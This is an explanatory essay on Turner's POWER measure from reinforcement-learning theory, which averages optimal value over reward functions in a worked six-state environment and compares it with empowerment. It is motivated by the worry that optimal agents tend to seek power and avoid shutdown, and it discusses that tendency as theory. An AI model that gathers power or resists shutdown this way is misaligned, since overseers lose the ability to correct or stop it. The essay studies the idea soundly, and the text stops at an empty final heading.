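# Power as average optimal value over reward functions: what the measure describes and whether it compares with a predictor's effect on people

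## Environments, goals and optimal value

POWER is a measure from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. It measures how well the best possible decision-maker could do from a given situation, averaged over many goals that the decision-maker might have. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) proposed it to make precise the old worry that almost any goal gives capable AI systems a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The capital letters distinguish the formal measure from "power" in its ordinary sense.

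Whether POWER is a property of a position in an environment or of the system that occupies the position depends on what exactly goes into the average. So does whether POWER can be compared with performative power, which measures how far a firm could change what people do by changing the model it uses to score or rank them.

### States, actions and rewards

The underlying model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, presents it as a loop. At each time step, a decision-maker, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. In the video game Pac-Man, the state is the picture on the screen.

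Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects empty cans. If it searches when its battery is high, the battery stays high with some fixed probability and otherwise drops to low. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Sutton and Barto also allow policies that randomise, but Turner needs only deterministic ones.

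The modeller has some choice about where to draw the line between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. Under this rule, a robot with a stronger arm is the same agent in a different environment, or in a different state of the same environment. This matters for deciding whether POWER describes positions or systems.

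A reward function assigns a number to each state and stands for one possible goal. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that a discounted sum of rewards, collected step by step, is a fairly specific assumption about what an agent ultimately wants, and he works with utilities over final outcomes instead. A goal like "pass through this room exactly once" is hard to express with rewards, because no assignment of numbers to rooms captures it unless the state also records where the agent has been.

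In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his plain-language companion to the paper. He stood by its narrow technical claims but called its picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic". He directed readers to another of his posts, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which explains that the number a programmer uses to train a system need not be what the trained system pursues. The definitions that follow use a reward function only to write down a goal and make no claim about how any real system came to have it.

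The last component is the discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.5, the next step's reward counts half as much as the present one, and the reward after that counts a quarter as much. When γ is near 0, rewards beyond the next step count for little. Turner calls an agent with γ near 1 "farsighted".

The optimal value of a state, for a given reward function and discount rate, is the largest discounted sum of reward that any policy can achieve from that state.

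### A six-state environment

An MDP without a reward function is called "rewardless". It specifies what can happen but not what anyone wants. The rewardless MDP below simplifies one that Turner and his co-authors drew for the 2021 version of the paper, retitled *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. It has six states, and every action leads to its next state with certainty.

- From Start, the agent can go to Stop, Left or Right. It can never come back.
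- From Stop, the agent can only remain in Stop.
- From Left, the agent can stay put or move to a state called Partner. From Partner it can only return to Left.
- From Right, the agent can stay put or move to a state called Twin. From Twin it can likewise stay put or go back to Right.

Turner uses the term "1-cycle" for a state that the agent can remain in. Stop, Left, Right and Twin are 1-cycles, but Partner is not. Stop is also a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

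In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the episode ends at a terminal state and all further rewards are zero, so a terminal state's value is always zero. In Turner's convention, the agent keeps collecting the terminal state's own reward at every step. If Stop always gave a reward of 0 and every other state gave one between 0 and 1, avoiding Stop would be best for practically every goal, and a theorem that agents avoid shutdown would only restate the convention. Under Turner's convention, stopping is best for some goals, and the convention alone doesn't determine how many.

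For example, a goal might assign rewards of 0 to Start, 0.6 to Stop, 0.1 to Left, 1.0 to Partner, 0.2 to Right and 0.8 to Twin. If γ is 0.9, staying forever in a state with reward r has a value of r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, so Stop has a value of 6.

From Left, staying put is worth only 1. Moving back and forth between Left and Partner is worth more. Each round trip takes two steps and adds 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.0, and each later trip counts for 0.81 as much as the one before, so the optimal value of Left is 1.0/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

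From Right, the best plan is to cross to Twin and stay there. The agent collects 0.2 immediately and a stream of rewards worth 8 starting one step later, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4. Staying in Right would yield 2, and alternating between the two would yield about 4.84. The optimal policy at Start is therefore to go right, and the optimal value there is 0 + 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66.

Partner has the highest reward of any state, but Left has the lowest value of the three destinations because the agent can be in Partner only every other step and receives Left's reward of 0.1 in between.

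The ranking also depends on γ. At γ = 0.5, Stop is worth 1.2, Right 1.0 and Left 0.8, so the optimal policy at Start goes directly to Stop. Twin's higher reward comes one step too late to make up for the 0.2 that precedes it. Turner calls such a change of policy an optimal policy shift, and proves that shifts can happen only where the agent can trade a smaller reward now for a larger one later. He also proves that the ranking of any two plans can reverse at most 2n − 2 times in an environment of n states, or ten times here. So for any one goal, the optimal policy eventually stops changing as γ rises towards 1. David Blackwell had established this in 1962, without the explicit bound.

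### Visit distributions

Working out values one policy at a time is tedious, and it obscures the fact that different policies can produce the same future. The environment has 24 policies, since there are three choices at Start and two each at Left, Right and Twin. But an agent that goes to Stop will never use its rule for Twin. From Start, the 24 policies produce only six different futures.

A visit distribution describes one such future. It counts how often the agent visits each state when it starts in a given state and follows a given policy, with a visit at step t counting as γ to the power t. If the transitions involve chance, it uses expected counts. The table lists every visit distribution available from Stop, Left and Right, with its value for the goal above at γ = 0.9.

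| From | What the agent does | Discounted visits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stays | Stop: 1/(1 − γ) | 6 |
| Left | Stays | Left: 1/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Left | Alternates with Partner | Left: 1/(1 − γ²); Partner: γ/(1 − γ²) | 5.26 |
| Right | Stays | Right: 1/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Right | Crosses to Twin and stays | Right: 1; Twin: γ/(1 − γ) | 7.4 |
| Right | Alternates with Twin | Right: 1/(1 − γ²); Twin: γ/(1 − γ²) | 4.84 |

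The counts in every row add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. One can think of each visit distribution as a way the environment allows an agent to divide ten units of discounted time among the states.

The value of a policy is then a simple product: multiply each state's count by its reward and add up. Crossing to Twin means one visit to Right and nine discounted visits to Twin, so its value is 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4, as before. If F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s, and r is the list of rewards, the optimal value of s is

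V(s) = the largest value of f · r, over all f in F(s).

Unlike the step-by-step sums, the formula separates r, which depends only on the goal, from the set F(s), which depends on the environment, the starting state and γ. We can therefore compute F(s) once and reuse it with each r to see what a state offers to agents with different goals.

Some entries in F(s) are redundant. For example, the counts for alternating between Right and Twin are a weighted average of the counts for the other two plans available from Right, with weight γ/(1 + γ) on staying in Right and 1/(1 + γ) on crossing to Twin and staying there. Its value is therefore the same weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Turner calls such a plan dominated, because deleting it would not lower the optimal value for any goal. Alternating between Left and Partner is not dominated. The agent cannot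 stay in Partner, so alternating is the best plan from Left whenever Partner has a higher reward than Left.

This begins to show why counting options is a poor guide to power. Left and Right each have two plans that matter, but the agent can spend nearly all its time in either of two states from Right, and in only one from Left.

### Power as the ability to achieve a range of goals

Optimal value measures how good a state is for one goal, not how much power the agent has there. With the rewards above and γ at 0.5, Stop is the best of the three destinations the agent can choose from Start, but hardly anyone would call an agent that is permanently stuck there powerful.

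Turner's companion post starts from the "dispositional view" of power described in the philosopher Faridun Sattarov's 2019 book *Power and Technology*. On this view, power is a "capacity, ability, or potential of a person or entity" to bring about outcomes that matter socially, politically or morally. Turner broadens this to the ability to achieve goals in general. By this definition, money increases a person's power because it helps with most things they might want, and losing a limb reduces their power.

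It is one view among several, and Sattarov does not present it as the correct one. According to an unfriendly review of his book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Power and Technology*, he treats the different analyses of power as complementary and contrasts dispositional "power to" with episodic "power over". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives Robert Dahl's 1957 formulation as a standard case of power over, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes once rejected the "power to" reading because it obscured conflict between people, but he later called power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". Some theorists hold that power over others is one kind of ability, while others think that the two are different concepts and that no single account will cover both.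 Turner's definition is clearly one of "power to", since it doesn't involve a second person.

The dispositional view concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it, which is a reason to look at the best available policy instead of observed behaviour. The view also covers a range of outcomes, so the measure averages over reward functions. A single reward function tests the ability to achieve only one goal, and the result depends as much on the goal as on the state. In the example, swapping the rewards of Stop and Partner while keeping γ at 0.9 raises the value of Stop from 6 to 10 and makes it the best of the three destinations, even though the agent's options are the same.

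So take several goals and average. The simplest collection has six members, each paying 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. With γ at 0.9 and equal weight on each:

- From Stop, the agent can serve one of the six goals. It collects 10 on that goal and 0 on the rest, an average of 1.67.
- From Left, it collects 10 on the Left goal and about 4.74 on the Partner goal, an average of 2.46.
- From Right, it collects 10 on the Right goal and 9 on the Twin goal, an average of 3.17.

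The order is now the one intuition suggests. POWER is essentially this average, rescaled and with the reward of the current state taken out.

The agent follows the best policy for each goal, and the results are averaged afterwards. If the rewards were averaged first, every state would have a reward of 1/6 and every future a value of 10/6, so Stop, Left and Right would tie at 1.67. Stop scores 1.67 either way, because an agent with only one possible future gains nothing from knowing its goal. The extra 0.79 at Left and 1.5 at Right come entirely from being able to fit the plan to the goal.

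The equal weights on the six artificial goals were an arbitrary choice, but some such choice is unavoidable. Turner describes the average as viewing the state from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function. Tarsney suggests that such ignorance might require a random goal to be as likely to favour one outcome as any other, with no assignment of utilities ruled out in advance. This changes the interpretation somewhat, because an average over goals can express either how versatile a position is or an observer's uncertainty about what a particular agent wants, and weights that suit one purpose may not suit the other.

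Tarsney also describes an agent's situation by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about, which plays much the same role as F(s). Such sets can be compared directly, without averaging over goals or weighting them, but many pairs of options then go unranked. For example, Stop and Left each offer a future that the other lacks, so neither set contains the other. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other instrumental goal useful for most final goals can rank all of an agent's options. An average always gives a ranking, but that ranking depends partly on the weights chosen for the goals.

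The philosophical definition also differs from the formula in what it counts as having power. Sattarov ascribes power to a person or entity, and his example is literacy, which a reader keeps even when asleep. The average above is a property of a state. It assumes that any agent in that state will find the best policy for every goal, so a skilled agent and a clumsy one get the same score there.

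## POWER defined and computed

### From an average to a measure

A state's average optimal value is its optimal value averaged over a collection of goals. The collection takes the form of a probability distribution D over reward functions:

V_D(s, γ) = the expected value of V_R(s, γ), for a reward function R drawn from D.

Here V_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under R. Giving six single-state goals equal weight was one choice of D. In the 2019 paper, Turner drew each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1. The 2021 version allows any D whose rewards stay within fixed bounds.

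Turner also gives a practical interpretation. Suppose a robot can get from any state to any other, receives a new task from D every so often, and has as much free time between tasks as it needs. The best use of its free time is to go to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there.

As a measure of power, though, V_D has two defects. It includes the reward of s itself, which the agent collects before it has done anything. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards fall evenly between 0 and 1, the average optimal value of Stop is 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, although an agent in Stop is equally stuck each time. POWER removes both defects:

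POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the expected value of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)], for R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent does not control. The remaining rewards start one step later, so each carries an extra factor of γ, which dividing by γ cancels. Their weights are then 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step from the next step onwards, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

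For the goal in the six-state example, with γ at 0.9, Right had an optimal value of 7.4 and a reward of 0.2. The expression for this one goal is therefore (0.1/0.9) × (7.4 − 0.2) = 0.8, which matches the reward of Twin, where the agent spends every step after the first.

When all states draw their rewards from the same distribution, subtracting R(s) lowers every state's average by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. The subtraction matters when D favours particular states. For example, if most goals gave Start a very high reward, Start would have a very high average optimal value, even though the agent leaves it at once and can never return. Subtracting R(s) removes that reward, so Start's POWER would not change.

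The subtraction removes only the reward from the first visit. An agent in Stop keeps collecting Stop's reward, and those later rewards count towards POWER even though the agent can't change them, so a trapped agent doesn't score zero. Turner proves that, with independent and identically distributed rewards, a state's POWER equals the average reward exactly when the state offers only one future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, a POWER of 0.5 means the agent has no choice, and only the excess over 0.5 reflects what the agent can do. A POWER of 0.667 therefore doesn't mean "a third more power" than 0.5.

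### The six-state environment again

Let each of the six states draw its reward independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1.

From Stop there is one future, so POWER is the expected value of a single draw, which is 1/2.

From Right, the agent can stay or cross to Twin and stay there. After the first step, which POWER leaves out, it receives either Right's reward forever or Twin's reward forever, and it picks the larger. POWER at Right is therefore the expected value of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x × x = x², so the larger draw has density 2x, and its mean is the integral of x × 2x from 0 to 1, or 2/3. The same result follows without calculus, because two random points cut the interval into three pieces of equal average length, so the upper point lies on average two thirds of the way up. With n draws, the expected maximum is n/(n +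 1).

From Left, the agent can stay or alternate with Partner. If it alternates, it is in Partner on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which together have weight 1/(1 + γ), and in Left on the even steps, with weight γ/(1 + γ). Both plans give it Left's reward on the even steps, and the better plan gives it the larger of the two rewards on the odd steps. Hence

POWER(Left, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

A similar calculation for Partner, where the agent must first go back to Left, gives (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ). Twin has the same POWER as Right by symmetry.

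| State | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Partner | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| Left | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right, Twin | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At very low γ, only the next step matters, and Left is as good as Right because both offer two places to go next. As γ rises, being unable to stay in Partner matters more, and Left becomes worse than Right.

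Delay also lowers POWER. If an agent must make ℓ forced moves before it reaches a state with a choice, its initial POWER is a weighted average of the average reward, with weight 1 − γ^ℓ, and the POWER of the state where the forced moves end, with weight γ^ℓ. Turner compares a state that offers two end states immediately with one that offers three after a forced step. Under uniform rewards, the first state has POWER 2/3, and the second has (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. The second state therefore has more POWER only if γ exceeds 2/3.

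### Formal properties

The formula is undefined at γ = 0, where it divides by zero, and at γ = 1, where the optimal value is generally infinite. Turner shows that POWER still has a limit at each end and is continuous over the whole range, even though the optimal policy for a particular goal can switch abruptly as γ changes. For one policy and one goal, the rescaled value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and its slope stays within a fixed bound. Choosing the best policy for each goal and then averaging over goals cannot produce a curve steeper than the steepest of these.

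POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, because an agent can at best receive that reward at every step. A state attains this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there. For six states with uniform rewards, the bound is 6/7, or about 0.857. Start's POWER comes fairly close, approaching about 0.808 as γ approaches 1. The four states where the agent can settle would alone give 4/5, and the option of alternating between Left and Partner adds about 0.008.

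If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, an agent in one can always move to the other and follow the best plan from there. The move takes one step, which has a weight of 1 − γ in the average. If all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states can therefore differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For Left and Partner at γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 and the actual difference is about 0.009. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01.

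Turner's 2019 version also proves that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, a state has at least as much POWER as any state it can reach. Two states that can reach each other, however long the route, therefore have equal POWER in the limit. In the six-state environment, the agent can't return to Start, and its first move lowers its POWER from 0.808 to 0.667, 0.583 or 0.5. Later moves don't change its POWER in the limit.

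This makes POWER near γ = 1 a measure of what an agent has irreversibly lost or kept. It suits concerns about shutdown, which an agent typically cannot undo, better than it suits questions about wealth. If a poor agent can certainly become rich again and a rich one can certainly become poor, both have the same POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1, however many years the recovery takes. POWER reflects the recovery time only when γ is clearly below 1.

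### Expected maximum and maximum expectation

Suppose an agent must choose between two end states whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent knows its goal, it chooses the end state with the higher reward and gets 2/3 on average. If it has to choose before it learns its goal, it can expect only 1/2 from either. The expected maximum of several quantities is never smaller than the maximum of their expectations, a case of Jensen's inequality. The difference here, 1/6, is the value to the agent of learning its goal before choosing.

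POWER is the 2/3, because it averages only after finding the best plan for each goal. Turner interprets D as an observer's prior beliefs about the agent's reward function. The observer is uncertain about the goal, but each possible agent in the average knows what it wants. Someone watching a stranger in an airport may not know whether the stranger wants to go to Oslo or Rome, but can still judge that an airport is a good place for a person who wants to travel, even if the stranger has already chosen a destination.

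What the agent knows, and when, can change the result considerably. Take an agent in Start, with γ close to 1:

- If it knows its goal from the beginning, it can expect about 0.808 per step, which is Start's POWER.
- If it learns its goal only after its first move, it should go to Right, where it can expect 2/3.
- If it never learns its goal, it can expect 1/2 whatever it does.

An agent that is unsure of its goal but expects to learn it has its own reason to keep its options open. The robot waiting for its next task is an example, and average optimal value is the right quantity here because the robot learns its task before it sets off. But this reason for seeking power comes from the agent's ignorance, so the argument is different from one about agents with fixed goals, even if both use the same numbers.

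Turner defines a "suboptimal POWER" for an agent that knows its goal but can't find the best plan. This version uses the policies the agent would actually come up with.

### Empowerment

POWER had a predecessor, empowerment, that does not depend on goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity, a concept from communication theory, is here the number of bits that could get through if the actions were a message sent, the later reading were the message received, and the agent chose its actions in the most informative way. Like POWER, empowerment concerns what the agent could do, so an agent can have high empowerment without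 ever using it.

Empowerment is calculated for the most informative way of choosing actions, and this can greatly change the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which all but one have the same effect. If the agent picked actions at random, the outcome would carry only about 0.05 nats of information (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits), because the odd action would come up about once in a hundred tries. If it used the odd action half the time, the outcome would carry about 0.69 nats, or one bit. Empowerment is the second value, which reflects the agent's two distinct choices. POWER also ignores duplicate actions, since they add no new futures.

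*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the circumstances an agent might be in, from empowerment computed separately for each state. The state-by-state version is the natural one to compare with POWER. It is also easy to work out by hand. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, it is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

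Suppose the agent in the six-state environment can observe which state it is in. From Stop, it can be in only one state n steps later, so its empowerment is zero bits. From Left, it can be in Left or Partner, and from Right, it can be in Right or Twin, so its empowerment is one bit in both cases. These values hold for every horizon n from 1 upwards, so empowerment never distinguishes Left from Right. It depends only on where the agent can be at the end of the n steps, and does not reflect that an agent in Partner has to leave again.

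#### Turner's counterexamples

In an appendix to the 2021 version, Turner objects first that someone has to pick empowerment's horizon n, and that n has no connection to the agent's discount rate. Letting n grow without limit doesn't always solve this, because empowerment may not converge. Suppose an agent starts in a hub with two side rooms, must enter one of them, and must then return to the hub. Its empowerment is one bit for odd n, when it could end up in either room, and zero for even n, when it is certain to be in the hub, so the value alternates as n grows. The hub's POWER under uniform rewards is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), the same as Left's, and converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

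Turner also compares two environments in which an agent passes through an intermediate state and then stays in a final one. A small version of each has two intermediate and two final states. In the "linked" environment, each intermediate state leads to its own final state, so one choice decides both. In the "free" environment, the agent can go from either intermediate state to either final state. In both, the agent can reach two states after one step and two at any later time, so empowerment is one bit at every horizon. Summing it over all horizons, with or without discounting, doesn't distinguish the environments either.

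But the free environment offers more control. If a goal rewards the first intermediate state and the second final state, only an agent in the free environment can reach both. POWER reflects this difference. Under uniform rewards, the starting state has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ in the free environment and about 0.617 at γ = 0.5 in the linked one. The gap is small and disappears as γ approaches 0, where only the intermediate state counts, or 1, where only the final state counts.

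#### What defenders of empowerment can answer

Turner concedes that empowerment could handle these cases if it measured the agent's influence on the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) mentions this extension as a known generalisation. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a version in which the agent can also react to what it sees along the way. In an environment without chance, this measure equals the logarithm of the number of different state sequences that the agent can produce within a fixed number of steps.

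Counting sequences resolves the counterexamples. The linked environment allows two sequences (one bit), and the free one allows four (two bits). The hub's value never falls as the window gets longer. The count also distinguishes Left from Right. Over ten steps, an agent starting in Right can produce 1,024 different sequences (10 bits), while one starting in Left can produce only 144 (about 7.2 bits) because it can never be in Partner twice in a row.

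Empowerment's horizon is still a free choice, but so is POWER's discount rate γ. The map of the environment doesn't determine γ, and Left's POWER runs from 0.667 down to 0.583 depending on its value. POWER also needs a reward distribution D, which empowerment doesn't. Turner's modest remaining claim is that a measure built from optimal value suits Markov decision processes better.

The two measures still capture different things. Of the 1,024 sequences available from Right, only two affect POWER: staying put, and crossing to Twin and staying there. The other 1,022 are dominated and would matter only to an agent whose goal depended on the sequence itself, such as being in Twin only on the third step.

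A simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gives some idea of how far the measures agree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 50,000 random states in 1,000 groups of 50. In each state, the agent had eight actions, which led with random probabilities to five outcomes. They compared empowerment with a score that rises with the sum of the agent's best chances of reaching each outcome. If the agent then remains in the outcome it reaches, this sum is five times the state's POWER under equal weights on five single-outcome goals, so the simulation also compares empowerment with a form of POWER. The average rank correlation within a group was 0.58, which means that the two scores put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order, so they are related but not interchangeable.

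Empowerment does much worse in the designed cases. In one, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and a robot controls what the person's actions can affect. The robot can block all four goals and leave the person seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are eight options and 8 × 8 × 8 sequences, or 9 bits. Or the robot can freeze the switches and open the way to the goals. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never, which makes 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switches, even in its improved form, although the person then can't achieve anything they might want.

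Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this result with a measure of goal attainment by Heitzig and Potham, which scores the chance that a person would achieve each candidate goal if they pursued it. They don't test POWER on the example, and it isn't obvious that POWER would do better. If the game has no time limit, γ is close to 1, and every state draws its reward independently and uniformly, POWER is roughly the expected maximum reward among the states where the person can stay. The seven switches have 128 settings, and the person can reach any of them and leave it in place, so the expected maximum is 128/129, or about 0.99. With the switches frozen, the person can settle in one of the four goal states or stay at the start, which gives 5/6, or about 0.83, so POWER is also higher when the person can change the switches.

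This happens because independent rewards treat every setting of the switches as something a person might want as much as any of the four goals. If only the goal states can carry a reward, the switchboard's POWER drops to 0 and the open route to the goals has a POWER of 4/5. A similar change works for empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, and a sensor that leaves out the switches would reduce the switchboard's empowerment to zero bits. Either way, someone has to specify which differences between states matter, through D for POWER and through the sensor for empowerment.

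## How the choice of goals changes the answer

POWER can't be calculated until someone chooses D. The earlier figures, such as 1/2 for Stop and 2/3 for Right, assume that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly. Suppose instead that D always gives a reward of 1 to Stop and 0 to every other state. An agent in Stop then receives the highest reward at every step, so Stop has a POWER of 1, the maximum under this D. Left and Right have a POWER of 0. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and ask in what sense such a dead end still has "less" POWER than a state with more options.

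A less extreme D can reverse the ranking too. POWER is an average over goals, so mixing two distributions mixes their POWER values in the same proportions. If a fraction q of goals reward only Stop and the rest have independent uniform rewards, Stop's POWER is q + (1 − q)/2 and Right's is 2(1 − q)/3. These are equal at q = 1/7, so an observer who thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that the agent wants only to be in Stop should assign Stop more POWER than Right.

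### What counts as a state

D assigns rewards to states, so POWER also depends on what the modeller counts as a state. In an example that is not from Turner's papers, an agent in a corridor can only walk into a room and stay there forever. With independent uniform rewards, the corridor's POWER is the expected value of one draw, or 1/2. Suppose the room also has a lamp, omitted from this model, that the agent can leave on or off as it enters. If the modeller records "room, lamp on" and "room, lamp off" as separate states, the agent can choose the better of two draws, and the corridor's POWER rises to 2/3 even if nobody cares about the lamp. With k recorded versions of the room, POWER is k/(k + 1), so the modeller can bring it as close to 1 as they like by describing the room in enough detail.

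The increase depends on the agent being able to choose the version. If a coin toss decided whether the lamp was on, the corridor's POWER would stay at 1/2.

Predictions of behaviour change in the same way. In the six-state environment, with independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going to Stop is the best first move for about 24% of goals. If the agent could choose among ten versions of Stop, stopping would be best for about 76%.

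Turner once accepted this objection but rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*. He argues that a task's dynamics and the way a system encodes its observations and actions determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up on a "game over" screen. Whether this screen is one state or an astronomical number of them depends on the encoding, which we can check. If it were an astronomical number, a reward function could distinguish between them all, and Turner accepts that optimal policies would then tend to die immediately.

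His reply works for a system that already exists, since its builders have fixed the encoding. But POWER depends on that encoding. Two robots that can do the same things in the same room get different POWER values if only one has a camera that shows the lamp. For a hypothetical future system, the encoding is also unknown.

Another objection Turner quotes involves a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog, each sequence of actions leads to its own state, and from every state the student faces the same branching tree of possible entries. All states then have equal POWER under independent and identically distributed rewards. The original values return if D includes only reward functions that ignore differences in the blog, much as they did when the switches were ignored in the switchboard example.

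### Comparing states across an orbit

In their theorems, Turner and colleagues start from any distribution D rather than look for a single correct one. They rearrange which states get which rewards, and compare two states under every such rearrangement, or permutation. For example, exchanging Stop and Twin turns a goal that gives a reward of 1 in Stop into one that gives a reward of 1 in Twin. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that permutations can produce from it, including D itself.

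When D rewards only Stop, its orbit has six members, one for each state that could hold the reward. The table gives the POWER of Stop, Left and Right under each member at γ = 0.9.

| Only rewarded state | POWER of Stop | POWER of Left | POWER of Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner | 0 | 0.526 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

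Right has more POWER than Stop under two members of the orbit, less under one, and the same under the other three. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, which Right wins.

They define "most" as follows. A quantity f is at least as large as a quantity g for most distributions if, for every D in the class considered,

(number of orbit members with f > g) ≥ (number of orbit members with f < g).

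Every member of the orbit counts once, and ties count for neither side. Right therefore wins against Stop even though it is strictly ahead in only a third of the orbit. A draw also satisfies the definition. Left is ahead of Right in two rows of the table and behind in two, so this orbit doesn't separate them. The 15 goals that give a reward of 1 to each of two states do separate them, because Right is ahead for seven and Left for five when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

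The definition allows exceptions within an orbit, but its condition must hold for every D. A single orbit in which Stop had more POWER than Right more often than it had less would refute the claim that Right has at least as much POWER for most distributions.

If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and "for most" means that the inequality holds. D may instead put all its probability on a single reward function. The sample goal used earlier gave the six states six different rewards, so its orbit has 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 members. Stop has more POWER than Right only when Stop's reward is higher than both Right's and Twin's, which happens in 240 of them, and Right has more in the other 480. The theorems also apply when we know exactly what the agent wants, because they compare that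 goal with its rearrangements.

For most distributions, Stop has no more POWER than Left, and for most, Left has no more than Right. But each comparison covers only one pair, and the two may hold for different members of an orbit. No row of the table has Stop, Left and Right in strictly increasing order.

### States with more futures

Counting quickly becomes impractical, because with 20 states an orbit can have more than 10¹⁸ members. But the structure of the environment can sometimes determine the result without a count.

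F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s. It contains a copy of the futures of another state s′ if we can swap states in pairs so that every undominated visit distribution from s′ becomes one available from s. Turner and colleagues prove that, at every γ from 0 to 1, s then has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions with bounded rewards.

The only future available from Stop is to remain in Stop. If we swap Stop and Right, that future becomes remaining in Right, which an agent in Right can choose. The futures available from Right therefore include a copy of the one available from Stop.

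The proof matches every distribution that favours Stop with another that favours Right. If Stop has more POWER than Right under some distribution D, then exchanging the rewards of Stop and Right gives a distribution D′ under which Right has more POWER.

1. Under D′, remaining in Right pays what remaining in Stop paid under D. Right's POWER under D′ is therefore at least as high as Stop's was under D.
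2. Under D′, remaining in Stop pays what remaining in Right paid under D. An agent in Right also had the option of crossing to Twin, so Stop's POWER under D′ is at most what Right's was under D.
3. Stop had more POWER than Right under D, so Right must have more than Stop under D′.

For example, suppose a goal gives rewards of 0.9 for Stop, 0.2 for Right and 0.5 for Twin. Stop leads by 0.9 to 0.5, the higher of the rewards for Right and Twin. After the rewards for Stop and Right are exchanged, Right leads Stop by 0.9 to 0.2.

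The exchange never turns two different distributions into the same one, so each distribution that favours Stop has its own match. At least as many members of the orbit therefore favour Right as favour Stop. The reverse doesn't follow, because Right has an extra undominated future, in which the agent crosses to Twin and stays there. No exchange can fit both of Right's undominated futures into Stop's single future. Turner and colleagues show that when a state has such an extra future, the opposite "for most" claim is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that the state has strictly more POWER whenever rewards are independent draws from the same continuous, bounded distribution.

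A copy must match when states are visited as well as which states are visited. In the earlier comparison, one state offered two end states immediately and the other offered three after a forced step. Their ranking depended on whether γ was above or below 2/3, so no theorem could rank them the same way at every γ. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that this result needs "hard-to-satisfy".

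### Which actions are optimal

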